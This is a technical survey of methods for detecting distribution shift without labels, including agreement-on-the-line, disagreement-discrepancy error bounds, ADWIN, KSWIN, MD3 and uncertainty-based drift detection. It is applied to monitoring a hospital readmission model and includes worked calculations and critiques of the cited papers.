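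On eight datasets where the line held, estimates from the better of their two estimators were off by an average of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Using agreement itself as the accuracy estimate was off by 2.6 to 9.0 points. So disagreement only roughly equals error under shift, and correcting it with the line helps. The method needs at least three models, but they can be checkpoints from a single training run. With checkpoints, the estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on one dataset and 3.6 on another. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the approach to large pretrained networks.

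The linear relationship between accuracy on old and new data doesn't always hold. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, networks with the same accuracy on the old data had very different accuracies on the new. The old accuracy explained only 26% of the variation in the new one (R² = 0.26). The relationship was also weaker for wildlife photos from new camera locations (R² = 0.74). In both cases, agreement between networks was also far from linear, which a user can see without labels. The estimates were off by about 5 points, though most competing methods did worse.

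The two lines coincided only for neural networks. For random forests, logistic regression, nearest neighbors and other classical models, the agreement line had a different slope and intercept from the accuracy line. This exception is more serious for the hospital because many models for patient records are of these kinds. The flipped-label tests by Sá Neves and colleagues showed a similar divide. On two streams with abrupt drifts, disagreement among decision trees caused 17 and 18 false alarms, compared with 1 and 0 for small neural networks.

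Theory only partly explains the pattern. In *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023) analyzed a simple network with a random, fixed first layer. They found that whether disagreement falls on a line depends on which sources of randomness the two models share and how many parameters they have. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, makes the line only approximate. The lines for error and disagreement can also have the same slope but different intercepts, so an error estimate that uses the disagreement line's intercept can be wrong.

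The accuracy line can also slope downward, so that models that do better on old data do worse on new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) produced this with handwritten digits whose colors were correlated with the correct answer in training but less so in testing. It happened when some training labels were wrong and the networks trained until they fitted those labels too. Stopping the training earlier restored the usual upward slope. Hospital records surely contain both wrong labels and misleading correlations, so the same could plausibly happen with them.

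The broadest recent test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), evaluated ten methods of predicting accuracy without labels, including agreement-on-the-line, on 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most of the methods worked well on artificial corruptions such as added noise or blur, but they generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies had used corrupted images most often, which probably made the methods look more reliable than they are.

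Two papers use a second model to help evaluate the first. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that performance estimates based only on the evaluated model become unreliable under shift because its predictions are biased, so it adds a foundation model as a second source. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) gives the first model's answer to a second language model and measures the probability the second model assigns to it, with a low probability suggesting an error. On three question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, this identified wrong answers better than the first model's own uncertainty did. The result supports comparing different models, but it concerns individual answers, not changes in the error rate over time.

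### A bound on the error

The hospital may not need an estimate of the error if it can get a reliable upper limit. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive one by comparing the deployed model h with a second model h′, called the critic. The disagreement discrepancy is

Δ(h, h′) = disagreement on new data − disagreement on old data.

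If the critic were always right, disagreement with it would be the same thing as error. So, writing y* for the true labels,

error on new data = error on old data + Δ(h, y*).

The last term is unknown. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train a critic to agree with the deployed model on old data and to disagree with it as much as possible on new data. They then assume that Δ(h, y*) is no larger than Δ(h, h′). The case for this assumption is that the critic is deliberately as unfavorable to the model as it can be, whereas nobody chose the truth for that purpose. If the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

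error on new data ≤ error on old sample + Δ(h, h′) on the samples + √[(n₀ + 4n₁) · ln(1/δ) / (2n₀n₁)],

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of old and new cases.

Suppose the hospital's model is wrong about 10% of 5,000 old patients, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of them and on 15% of 5,000 new patients, a discrepancy of 12 points. With δ = 0.01, the allowance for sampling error is 4.8 points, so the error on new patients is at most 10 + 12 + 4.8 = 26.8%. The bound stays low if no critic can disagree with the model much more on new patients than on old ones.

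Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets with critics that were linear functions of the network's output scores. The true error was within the bound in 98.9% of cases, while the most accurate competing estimate covered the true error in only 30%. Because the bound is conservative, it was off by 15 points on average, compared with 6.7 for that competitor.

The bound held less often, in only 75% of cases, for networks trained to represent old and new data similarly. Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted this from the assumption. If a network's features barely distinguish old inputs from new ones, no critic built on those features can agree with the model on the old inputs while disagreeing with it on the new ones, however wrong the model has become.

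The bound also holds only if the relation between records and outcomes stays the same. If the home visits change the outcomes but not the records, every critic disagrees with the model equally often before and after. The discrepancy is zero, so the bound stays near the old error rate while the actual error rate rises.

The worst critic is hard to find because training can't directly maximize a count of disagreements and has to use a smooth substitute. In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that with more than two classes, the earlier substitutes can miss the worst critic even with unlimited data, which makes the bound too low. Their replacement found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. With both the old and new substitutes, though, the true error exceeded the bound too often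 when δ was small. The two are equivalent for a readmission forecast, which has only two classes.

The critic can also make the bound needlessly high by disagreeing with the model on new patients who resemble old ones. For these patients, the model's record on the old ones is good evidence of how well it will perform. *ODD* (2025) adjusts the training to discourage such disagreement, and it gave tighter bounds on synthetic data.

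Detectron and D3M use models' disagreement on new data to raise alarms rather than compute a bound. Their guarantees also have conditions. For example, *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proves that D3M detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions about how the data change.

### What a rise in disagreement implies

For two classes, the arithmetic of the 80% example gives an exact condition. Let q be the share of members that vote with the majority, and let p be how often the majority is right. Then

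error of a random member = disagreement + (2q − 1)(q − p).

After the home visits begin, this is 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, as before. The factor q − p is the ensemble's overconfidence, and the factor 2q − 1 weights it more heavily when the majority is larger. If average disagreement across all patients rises, average error also rises unless the average product of these two factors falls by at least as much.

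Disagreement changes by the same amount as error if the ensemble is perfectly calibrated before and after the shift, because the gap between them is zero both times. A constant amount of overconfidence also works, because the gap stays the same. If the shift makes the ensemble more overconfident, error rises by more than disagreement does, so the alarm is correct but underestimates the increase in error.

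Disagreement can rise without an increase in error when members become less overconfident on the new data. Suppose that 90% of members voted with the majority on the original data, and the majority was right 80% of the time. Disagreement was then 0.18, and a random member's error was 0.26. On the new patients, 80% of members vote with the majority, which is right 90% of the time. Disagreement rises to 0.32, but the error is still 0.26.

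The hospital can't rule this out from unlabeled records, because p depends on the outcomes. It can check whether error rose with disagreement in earlier months whose labels have since arrived. Relying on that pattern still means assuming that the next shift will resemble the earlier ones, and Rosenfeld and Garg note that some such assumption is unavoidable.

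## How ADWIN and KSWIN decide that a signal has changed

The hospital computes a disagreement score for every discharged patient, and these scores vary between patients even when nothing has changed. In the coin example, CUSUM could tell a change from luck because it used the known probabilities of heads before and after the change. The hospital doesn't know what its scores will look like after a drift, so ADWIN and KSWIN instead compare newer scores with older ones. They accept any sequence of numbers, so the hospital could also give them the model's errors once the labels arrive.

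### ADWIN's adaptive window

A detector that compares recent scores with earlier ones needs a window that sets how far back it looks. A longer window makes the averages less noisy but slows the detector's reaction to change. Bifet and Gavaldà designed ADWIN so that users wouldn't have to guess the right length (*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, 2007). Its window grows while the scores look stable and shrinks when they don't.

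For each new score, ADWIN does the following:

1. It adds the score to the window.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, in every possible way, and compares the means of the two parts.
3. If the means differ by more than a threshold ε for any split, it signals a change. It then drops the oldest scores until no split exceeds its threshold.

A fall in the mean triggers an alarm just as a rise does, so the hospital has to check the direction itself.

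A tutorial for CapyMOA, a Python library for data streams, runs ADWIN on 2,000 values. The first 1,000 are all 0 or 1, and the rest are between 6 and 11. ADWIN signals a change after value 1,024 and again after value 1,088, probably because some old values were still in the window after the first alarm. Both alarms fall on multiples of 32 because common implementations test the window only once every 32 values.

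### The threshold for a difference in means

Let n₀ and n₁ be the numbers of scores in the older and newer parts, and let n = n₀ + n₁. The original threshold is

ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / (2m)], where m = 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁),

and δ is a probability that the user chooses. The formula rests on Hoeffding's inequality. If all the scores are independent, lie between 0 and 1 and have the same expected value, the two means differ by more than ε with a probability of at most 2 · exp(−2mε²). The threshold keeps this below δ/n for each split. There are fewer than n splits, so the probability that any of them exceeds its threshold by chance is below δ.

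Suppose the 500 older scores have a mean of 0.05 and the 500 newer ones a mean of 0.15, and δ is 0.002. Then m = 250, and

ε = √[ln(2,000,000) / 500] ≈ 0.17.

The means differ by only 0.10, so ADWIN raises no alarm at this split.

The value m is half the harmonic mean of the two lengths, although Khan and Sadaoui, like many others, call it the harmonic mean. When both lengths are 500, m is 250. Using the harmonic mean, 500, would lower the threshold to 0.12, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

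ADWIN's sensitivity parameter δ enters the threshold only through a logarithm, so changing it has a modest effect. Making δ ten times smaller raises the threshold in the example from 0.170 to 0.183. *Autoregressive Based Drift Detection Method* (Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill, 2022) mistakenly describes δ as the difference in means that triggers an alarm. If that were so, a δ of 0.002 would make the detector fire almost constantly.

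Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any scores between 0 and 1, including scores that are always exactly 0 or 1. Disagreement scores usually vary much less, so the threshold is higher than it needs to be. Bifet and Gavaldà therefore offer a second one, which uses the variance σ² of all the scores in the window:

ε = √[(2/m) · σ² · ln(2/δ′)] + (2/(3m)) · ln(2/δ′).

Here δ′ is the share of δ available for each split. With δ′ = δ/n and a variance of 0.01, the two terms are 0.033 and 0.037, which add up to a threshold of 0.07. The rise from 0.05 to 0.15 now triggers an alarm.

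The first term relies on the difference in means being roughly normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when there are very few scores. The second term compensates by raising the threshold when either part is small. With five scores in each part, the second term alone exceeds 1, so no change in scores between 0 and 1 can trigger an alarm.

### Compressing the window into buckets

Testing every split would take too long once the window holds many thousands of scores. The efficient version of ADWIN groups the scores into buckets and stores only summary statistics for each bucket, such as the sum and variance. Each new score starts in its own bucket. With the usual setting, when more than five buckets have the same size, the two oldest of them merge into one twice as large.

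ADWIN then tests only the splits that fall between buckets. A window of 1,000 scores takes about 35 buckets, and a window of a million takes fewer than 80. The newest scores are in the smallest buckets, so ADWIN can locate a recent change fairly precisely. It locates older changes less precisely because the possible splits are farther apart.

Because the number of splits now grows only with the logarithm of n, Bifet and Gavaldà use δ′ = δ/ln n in the variance-based threshold. This lowers the threshold in the example from 0.07 to 0.05. The correction is weaker than a strict one, which would divide δ by the number of splits (about 34 in this window) instead of by ln 1,000 (about 7).

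The choice between the two thresholds strongly affects the detection delay. Suppose the window holds 5,000 older scores with a mean of 0.05, and the mean then rises to 0.15 while the spread around it stays the same. ADWIN needs about 100 new scores to detect this change with the variance-based threshold and about 970 with the Hoeffding threshold. At 100 discharges a day, the delay is one day with the variance-based threshold and almost ten with the Hoeffding threshold. The Python library Menelaus has a "conservative_bound" option, which is off by default.

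### What ADWIN guarantees

Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on ADWIN's false alarms and missed changes. If the expected score is constant throughout the window, the probability of an alarm at any one test is at most δ. If some split divides the window into two parts whose expected scores differ by more than 2ε, ADWIN keeps at most the newer part with probability at least 1 − δ. With the Hoeffding threshold and two halves of 500 scores each, the second guarantee covers only changes larger than 0.34, though ADWIN can detect smaller ones.

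Both guarantees assume that the scores are independent and lie between 0 and 1, but scores from patients admitted during the same flu outbreak may well be correlated. With the variance-based threshold, the guarantees also depend on how accurate the normal approximation is.

The limit on false alarms applies to each test separately, so the risk grows with the number of tests. With 100 discharges a day and a test every 32 patients, the hospital runs about 1,140 tests a year. At δ = 0.002, the guarantee allows an average of up to 2.3 false alarms a year. The actual number with the Hoeffding threshold should be much lower, because that threshold is very conservative.

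### KSWIN's comparison of distributions

*Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (Raab, Heusinger and Schleif, 2020) introduced KSWIN as part of a classifier that adapts to drift. KSWIN keeps a window of fixed length n. After each new score, it compares the r newest scores with r scores drawn at random from the other n − r, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check whether the two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution.

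For any value x, let F_new(x) be the share of the newer sample that is at most x, and F_old(x) the same share of the older one. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest gap between them:

D = maxₓ |F_new(x) − F_old(x)|.

KSWIN signals a change if

D > √(−ln α / r),

where α is the significance level, the intended probability of a false alarm in one test. With α = 0.005 and r = 30, the threshold is √(5.30/30) ≈ 0.42. Suppose 10 of the 30 newest scores and 25 of the 30 older ones are at most 0.1. The gap at that value is 15/30 = 0.5, so KSWIN raises an alarm.

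The usual formula for a two-sided test uses ln(α/2) instead of ln α, which would give a threshold of 0.45. Raab and colleagues' version therefore produces false alarms slightly more often than α suggests. With 30 scores in each sample, D is always a multiple of 1/30, so the smallest distance that exceeds 0.42 is 13/30. If scores are independent and never tied, and nothing has changed, a distance at least this large occurs in about 0.65% of tests.

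A larger r makes the test more sensitive. With r = 300, a distance of 0.13 would be enough to detect a change. Raab and colleagues chose 30 because a test with large samples produces many false positives on an endless stream.

KSWIN's window has a fixed size, so with a window of 100 scores and 100 discharges a day, it only compares patients from about the last day. After an abrupt drift, the contrast is greatest when the newest 30 scores all come from after the change and the other 70 from before it. About 70 patients later, the whole window comes from after the change, and KSWIN can no longer detect it. A slow drift over several months would probably never produce a large enough distance in KSWIN's window, whereas ADWIN's window can grow to cover those months.

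Raab and colleagues also point out that the test can miss changes when a stream keeps switching between two distributions, because the older sample can contain the same mixture as the newer one.

### Changes in the mean and changes in shape

ADWIN tests for a difference in means, while KSWIN compares whole distributions, so KSWIN can detect changes that leave the mean unchanged. Suppose every patient used to have a disagreement score close to 0.1. Now the ensemble members agree completely on 90% of patients, who score 0, and are evenly divided on the other 10%, who score 1. The mean is still 0.1, so ADWIN has nothing to detect. But 90% of the new scores are below all of the old ones, so the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is about 0.9, and KSWIN raises an alarm.

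KSWIN can miss a large change that affects only a few patients. Suppose all scores used to be near 0.05, and a tenth of patients now score 0.95 while the rest stay the same. The mean rises by 0.09, to 0.14. With 500 scores before the change and 500 after, ADWIN's variance-based threshold is about 0.076, so the rise triggers an alarm. But the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.1, because 90% of the scores haven't changed. This distance can't exceed the share of patients affected, although random samples of 30 will sometimes show a larger one. With the usual settings, KSWIN is therefore unlikely to detect a new group of patients that makes up a tenth of admissions, even if the ensemble disagrees strongly about all of them.

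KSWIN also loses its advantage when each score is either 0 or 1, as with a model's errors or the votes of a two-member ensemble. Only the share of ones can then change, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the difference between the two samples' shares. If the error rate rises from 10% to 40%, the distance is typically about 0.3, which is still too small to trigger an alarm with 30 scores in each sample.

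### Scaling the scores

ADWIN's formulas assume scores between 0 and 1. The vote disagreement rate is always in this range, and so is mutual information in bits when there are two classes. The variance of the predicted probabilities is at most 0.25, so the hospital can multiply it by four. With C classes, the hospital can divide entropy or mutual information in bits by log₂ C. The standard deviation of predicted lengths of stay has no natural maximum, so the hospital would have to choose one and cap larger values.

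The scale of the scores affects the result even when every score is within the range. In the first example, dividing all scores by ten would reduce the difference in means from 0.10 to 0.01 and the variance from 0.01 to 0.0001. The first term of the variance-based threshold would also shrink tenfold, but the second would stay at about 0.024, so the same change would no longer trigger an alarm. This could easily happen with mutual information, which is often tiny. Multiplying the scores by a constant restores the sensitivity, but scores that then exceed 1 have to be capped for the guarantees to apply. CapyMOA's tutorial uses values of up to 11, which are outside the range, but this does no harm there because the change is so large.

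KSWIN avoids this problem because its distance depends only on the order of the scores. The distance stays the same if the hospital multiplies the scores by ten or takes their logarithms.

With ADWIN, the hospital should fix the scale of the scores in advance. If it kept rescaling by the largest score so far, one patient with an extreme score would make all later scores smaller, and ADWIN could falsely report a change.

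### Default settings

ADWIN's defaults are fairly standard. The *ADWINConfig* page for Frouros, another Python library, lists a δ of 0.002, a test every 32 scores and at most five buckets of each size. Raab and colleagues used the same δ in their experiments.

KSWIN's defaults vary widely between implementations. scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN* has an α of 0.005, a window of 100 and an r of 30. According to its documentation, α is "very sensitive" and should be below 0.01. Frouros' *KSWINConfig* also compares samples of 30 but sets α to 0.0001, which raises the threshold from 0.42 to 0.55. heimdall's *dfr_kswin*, a version for the programming language R, uses an α of one in ten million, a window of 1,500 and an r of 500. Its threshold is only 0.18 by Raab and colleagues' formula. Although its α is the strictest, it can detect much smaller changes than the others because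 its samples are larger. But it needs several days of discharges to fill the newer sample. KSWIN "with default settings" in a paper could therefore refer to very different detectors.

### KSWIN's repeated tests

KSWIN runs a new test after every score, and its threshold doesn't account for the number of tests. At 100 discharges a day, the hospital would run 36,500 tests a year. If each has a 0.65% chance of a false alarm, about 240 will signal a change in a year when nothing has changed. These alarms tend to come in clusters, because two consecutive tests share 29 of their 30 newest scores. Setting α = 0.0001 reduces the expected number of false alarms to about three a year.

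Raab and colleagues used α = 0.0001 to account for repeated testing. They derive it from the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, but they give 0.05/60 as 0.0001 when it is about 0.0008. Neither value corrects for all the tests on a stream, because the number of tests keeps growing.

If the hospital monitors several scores, it runs more tests. Raab and colleagues apply KSWIN to each input feature separately and signal drift if any feature exceeds the threshold. A model with 48 features would require 48 tests per patient.

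Because KSWIN draws randomly from the older scores, two runs on the same data can raise alarms at different times unless they use the same random seed.

### KSWIN's first experiments

Raab and colleagues compared KSWIN with ADWIN and two other detectors, DDM and EDDM, on 12 synthetic streams of 100,000 time steps each. All four monitored the input features, not a model's errors. KSWIN made 20,659 correct detections, ADWIN 71, EDDM 33 and DDM none. KSWIN also made the most false detections, 51,040 compared with 173 for ADWIN.

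KSWIN looks much worse when these numbers are converted to percentages. It raised an alarm at 5.2% of the time steps with a drift and at 6.4% of those without one, so an alarm was no evidence of a drift at that moment. The test was also unusual because almost all of its 400,004 drifts came from four streams, which each had a drift at 99,999 of their 100,000 steps. The other eight streams had one drift each. When nearly every step is a drift, a detector that often raises alarms will get many correct detections regardless of what triggers them.

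Raab and colleagues argue that false alarms are "not critical" because their classifier adapts to recent data after each one. In a second experiment, they discarded a simple classifier, naive Bayes, at every alarm and trained a new one on the latest data. Average accuracy was 78% with KSWIN and 71% with ADWIN, although KSWIN was best on only four streams. Frequent retraining can help when the data change constantly and labels arrive immediately. The hospital waits 30 days for its labels, so a false alarm would more likely send its staff looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

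### Comparisons on a model's errors

Most comparisons of change detectors use a model's errors as the input, and they often include two older methods, Page-Hinkley and DDM. *Robust Outlier Detection and Low-Latency Concept Drift Adaptation for Data Stream Regression* (2025) describes Page-Hinkley as adding up how far each value exceeds the average, less a small tolerance, and signaling a change when the total passes a threshold. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) describes DDM as tracking the model's error rate and signaling a change when the rate rises well above its minimum.

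*Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tested ten detectors, not including KSWIN, with default settings on 16 datasets. The detectors generally did worse on gradual drifts than on abrupt ones, because a gradual drift causes no sudden change in the error rate.

They also show how much the results depend on the model that makes the errors. On one synthetic stream with gradual drifts, they ran ADWIN, CUSUM and DDM with three classifiers, naive Bayes and two decision trees. With naive Bayes, ADWIN missed 40% of the drifts and took an average of 518 inputs to detect the others, while CUSUM missed 60% and took 2,858. But ADWIN raised a false alarm about every 9,700 inputs, compared with every 91,000 for CUSUM. With all three classifiers, ADWIN was faster than CUSUM and missed no more drifts, though its false alarms were about 7 to 10 times as frequent. DDM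 was much less consistent, raising a false alarm every 238,000 inputs with naive Bayes and every 1,400 with one of the decision trees.

In *What Changed?* (2026), ADWIN with default settings missed 60% of the drifts on SEA, a synthetic stream whose labels depend on a simple threshold, while Page-Hinkley and DDM each missed 5%. ADWIN's false-alarm rate was 0.18, compared with 0.13 for Page-Hinkley and 0.65 for DDM. *What Changed?* then adjusted each detector to try to eliminate false alarms on data without drift. Page-Hinkley needed a threshold so high that it missed every SEA drift, and DDM raised false alarms at every setting tried. ADWIN still missed 60% of the SEA drifts, so it did better than Page-Hinkley on that stream when neither was allowed a false alarm.

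Khan and Sadaoui compared six window-based detectors, including ADWIN and KSWIN. They measured how well a classifier performed when it retrained after each alarm, so their scores reflect the retraining as well as the detection. On the synthetic streams, the detectors scored almost the same. On two real streams, naive Bayes had an average AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance) of 0.54 with KSWIN and 0.78 with each of the others. The KSWIN results may be a copying error, because all of them on the real streams are identical to those of an unrelated detector, FTDD, in another table. If they are correct, KSWIN's weakness with inputs of 0 and 1 might explain the gap.

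Cerqueira and colleagues inserted artificial drifts into seven real datasets and compared 14 detectors. Three less familiar ones, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, consistently did best. The team chose each detector's settings by testing it on six datasets and evaluated it on the seventh, which worked significantly better than using the default settings. A hospital could do something similar by inserting artificial changes into its own past scores and choosing the settings that detect them with a tolerable number of false alarms.

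## Methods that pass a model's uncertainty to a drift detector

Most of the comparisons above gave change detectors a model's errors, which the hospital learns 30 days late. Several methods instead give the detector a score of the model's uncertainty about each patient, which is usually available on the day of discharge. These methods differ in how they compute the score and what they do after an alarm.

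### Early proposals

*Classifier Ensembles for Detecting Concept Change in Streaming Data* (Kuncheva, 2008) proposed detecting change with an ensemble of change detectors, rather than an ensemble of models trained for the same prediction task. In its example, each of 15 detectors groups the data into two, three or four clusters and raises an alarm when the latest 5 to 25 points fit those clusters unusually badly. The ensemble raises an alarm when at least two detectors do. Individual detectors each missed the change in 4 to 13 of 100 runs, while the ensemble missed it in one. The ensemble also detected the change fastest, though some individual detectors had fewer false alarms.

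Kuncheva gave three reasons to look for changes without labels. The inputs may change before the error rate rises. The labels may come late, as when a bank learns only after two years whether a loan was good. Finally, a change can make a more accurate model possible. Suppose one of two classes moves away from the boundary between them. The old model now makes slightly fewer errors, so an error monitor does not detect the change, but a newly trained model could make far fewer.

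In 2009, Chinavle and colleagues ran an ensemble of spam filters and used the average agreement between pairs of filters to decide when to retrain. They also checked the filters against labeled emails from time to time, in case a change had misled most of them in the same way. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) cites this work as an example of monitoring disagreement between models. It also cites Kuncheva's paper as an example, although that paper doesn't monitor disagreement.

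### The common procedure

Later methods follow much the same steps:

1. The model, or each member of an ensemble, predicts the outcome for a new input.
2. The monitor converts the prediction into an uncertainty score.
3. The change detector adds the score to the earlier ones and tests for a change.
4. After an alarm, the user obtains labels for a batch of inputs.
5. The user retrains the model with the new labels.
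6. The detector starts again with the retrained model's scores.

The last step is needed because a retrained model has its own typical level of uncertainty. If the detector compared the new model's scores with the old model's, the retraining itself could trigger an alarm.

Steps 4 and 5 assume that the user can get labels on request. This is realistic for spam, since someone can read the emails. But no expert can tell the hospital today whether a patient will return within 30 days. If the hospital needs labels for 500 patients discharged after the alarm, it has to wait five days for the discharges and another 30 for the outcomes. In the meantime, staff could still use the alarm as a reason to look for the cause or rely less on the model.

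### Counting the uncertain inputs

Sethi and Kantardzic's method, MD3 (short for Margin Density Drift Detection), tracks the share of inputs on which an ensemble is uncertain. The ensemble consists of 20 decision trees, each trained on a random half of the features. A patient falls within the ensemble's "margin" if the average predicted probability of returning, p̄, satisfies

|p̄ − (1 − p̄)| ≤ 0.5,

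which means that p̄ is between 0.25 and 0.75. If each tree simply votes for an outcome, this happens when at most 15 of the 20 agree. The margin density is the share of recent patients within the margin. MD3 also works with a single support vector machine, a classifier that has a margin on either side of its decision boundary.

Training the trees on different features makes them react differently to drift. Suppose some trees rely on laboratory values and others on age and earlier admissions. If a new test kit shifts the laboratory values, the first group's votes may change while the second group's stay the same, which raises disagreement.

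This works less well when all the features shift together, because the trees can then change their votes and still agree. In a test with two features and one tree for each, such a drift raised the error rate by 50 percentage points but left the margin density unchanged. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drifts rare in practice and recommend other detectors for them.

MD3 updates the margin density after every input:

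MDₜ = λ · MDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) · Sₜ, where λ = (N − 1)/N.

Sₜ is 1 if the input is within the margin and 0 otherwise. With N = 500, each new patient has a weight of 0.2%, and the weights of earlier patients gradually shrink.

MD3 raises an alarm when the margin density is more than two standard deviations from its reference value, instead of using ADWIN or KSWIN. To get the reference value and the standard deviation, Sethi and Kantardzic split the training data into five parts, train on four, measure the margin density on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been held out once. A standard deviation estimated from five numbers is imprecise, so the rate of false alarms could vary a lot between applications.

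A fall in margin density also counts as a change, because drift can move inputs out of the margin to places where the trees agree on the wrong answer. In one synthetic test, the error rate rose by 41 points while the ensemble's margin density fell by 19.

After an alarm, MD3 requests labels for the next N inputs. It retrains the model only if accuracy on them is more than two standard deviations below its reference value. This check separates harmful shifts from harmless ones, but every alarm requires N labels, even if the model doesn't need retraining.

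### How MD3 performed

Sethi and Kantardzic first took six ordinary datasets and created a drift halfway through each by exchanging the values of some features for one class. When they exchanged the most informative quarter of the features, accuracy fell by 9 to 40 points. MD3 detected all six drifts and raised one false alarm. HDDDM, an input monitor that compares histograms of the features, also detected all six but raised six false alarms. When they exchanged the least informative quarter instead, accuracy hardly changed. MD3 raised no alarms, while HDDDM raised 12.

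These drifts suit MD3, however, because three quarters of the features do not change, and trees that rely on those features can disagree with trees that rely on the changed ones.

The next test used four security datasets with natural drifts, covering spam, phishing websites and network attacks. MD3 raised six alarms, and the labels confirmed a drop in accuracy after four of them. HDDDM raised 12, and the labels confirmed five. These counts are too small to show precisely how much better MD3 is, but they are consistent with the first experiment.

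On average, MD3 needed labels for 11% of the inputs in these four datasets, and HDDDM needed them for 19%. Average accuracy was 90.7% with MD3, 88.3% with HDDDM and 72.8% without any retraining. A detector that used every label reached 91.6%. On the phishing data, MD3 was less accurate than HDDDM because it retrained the model less often. It retrained once and reached 90.8%, while HDDDM retrained twice and reached 92.8%.

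In all these experiments, a support vector machine made the predictions, and the ensemble of trees only determined when to retrain it. A hospital could therefore keep its existing model and train a separate ensemble to monitor the data. But the ensemble may depend on different features from the deployed model, so the ensemble's uncertainty may rise when the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

MD3 also needs a monitor that uses many features. When the monitor was a logistic regression that used as few features as possible, MD3 detected no drift in the phishing data, and accuracy was the same as without retraining. MD3 worked much better with an ensemble of logistic regressions, each using its own subset of features.

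### Passing uncertainty to ADWIN

Margin density counts a patient with an average probability of 0.26 the same as one with 0.5, so it discards information about how uncertain the model is. Uncertainty Drift Detection, the method in *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty* (Baier, Schlör and colleagues, 2021), keeps this information. It runs each input through a single neural network 50 or 100 times with dropout switched on to get an uncertainty score, then passes the score to ADWIN, which looks for a change in the mean.

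The score is predictive entropy for classification and the variance of the predictions for regression, so only the regression version monitors disagreement separately from other uncertainty.

After an alarm, the method retrains the network on the original training data plus the latest inputs, which amount to 1% of the stream. Keeping the old data makes the training set larger but can slow adaptation if the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

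For each stream, Baier and colleagues look for a value of ADWIN's sensitivity parameter that gives one alarm on a validation sample. If their initial value gives no alarm, they assume that the sample contains no drift and use the default of 0.002. They mistake the parameter for a difference in means, as Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill do. The parameter has only a modest effect on ADWIN's threshold, so tuning it can't fully correct for scores on very different scales.

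In two synthetic streams, Uncertainty Drift Detection found every real drift with no false alarms, with average delays of 133 and 247 inputs. It also did not flag changes in the inputs that left their relation to the labels unchanged. KSWIN, applied to each input feature, had shorter delays of 66 and 50 inputs but raised 17 and 11 false alarms.

But Baier and colleagues created the real drifts by changing the distribution of some features, so the inputs changed as well. Their result doesn't show that the method can detect a change in P(Y|X) alone, and they acknowledge that it can't. They assume such changes are uncommon in practice, though the nurses' home visits would be an example.

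They also sorted the inputs in each stream of real data into ten groups by uncertainty and found that predictions were generally worse in the more uncertain groups. This supports using uncertainty in place of error, but a relationship across individual inputs doesn't guarantee that average uncertainty will rise whenever the error rate does.

### An ensemble that protects training records

Varshney and Torra also pass predictive entropy to ADWIN, but their ensemble is designed to protect the privacy of the people in the training data. An attacker who can inspect an ordinary model may be able to work out which records it was trained on. Varshney and Torra therefore train many networks on samples that share no records and group those that end up with nearly the same weights. They average the networks in each of the largest groups to produce one member of the ensemble. Since several separate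 sets of records could have produced the same member, an attacker has more difficulty telling which records the developers used.

This would appeal to a hospital, but the privacy method looks for networks that turn out alike, while a disagreement monitor needs members that differ. If all the networks fall into one group, only one ensemble member remains. Varshney and Torra suggest using different initial weights to get more groups, but each group then has fewer networks and protects privacy less.

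Experiments tested the method on seven datasets, with ADWIN's δ set to 0.001. Small networks were trained on the first 10% of each dataset, and the rest was processed in batches of 2%. For comparison, the experiments included networks with differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit how much any one record can influence the result.

Heavy noise sometimes hid the drift. On a stream of sensor measurements of flying insects, with abrupt changes in temperature, ADWIN raised no alarms under the heaviest noise. It raised 14 or 16 with the private ensemble, depending on the size of the networks, and 24 when it monitored errors using all the labels. On electricity prices, the heaviest noise reduced the number of alarms to 13 or 14, compared with 37 for the error monitor. But on a synthetic stream called Sine, ADWIN raised 27 or 31 alarms with the noisy networks, close to the error monitor's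 28.

A detector can raise more alarms without detecting drift any better. The abrupt insect stream contains five sudden temperature changes, according to Baier and colleagues, who also used it, so at most five of the 24 alarms can be first detections of separate changes. The electricity data had only about 45 batches after the initial training, so if ADWIN raised at most one alarm per batch, 37 alarms would mean retraining after most of them.

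### Training a model to imitate the deployed one

*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) monitors the disagreement between two models: the deployed model, called the "teacher", and a "student" trained to reproduce the teacher's predictions on the training data. For each new input, STUDD records a 1 if their predictions differ and a 0 if they match, and passes these numbers to the Page-Hinkley test. After an alarm, STUDD discards both models and trains new ones on the latest labeled inputs, usually 1,000 of them.

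The student learns to imitate the teacher on familiar inputs but may fail to do so on unfamiliar ones. One of the monitors Werner and colleagues tested works similarly.

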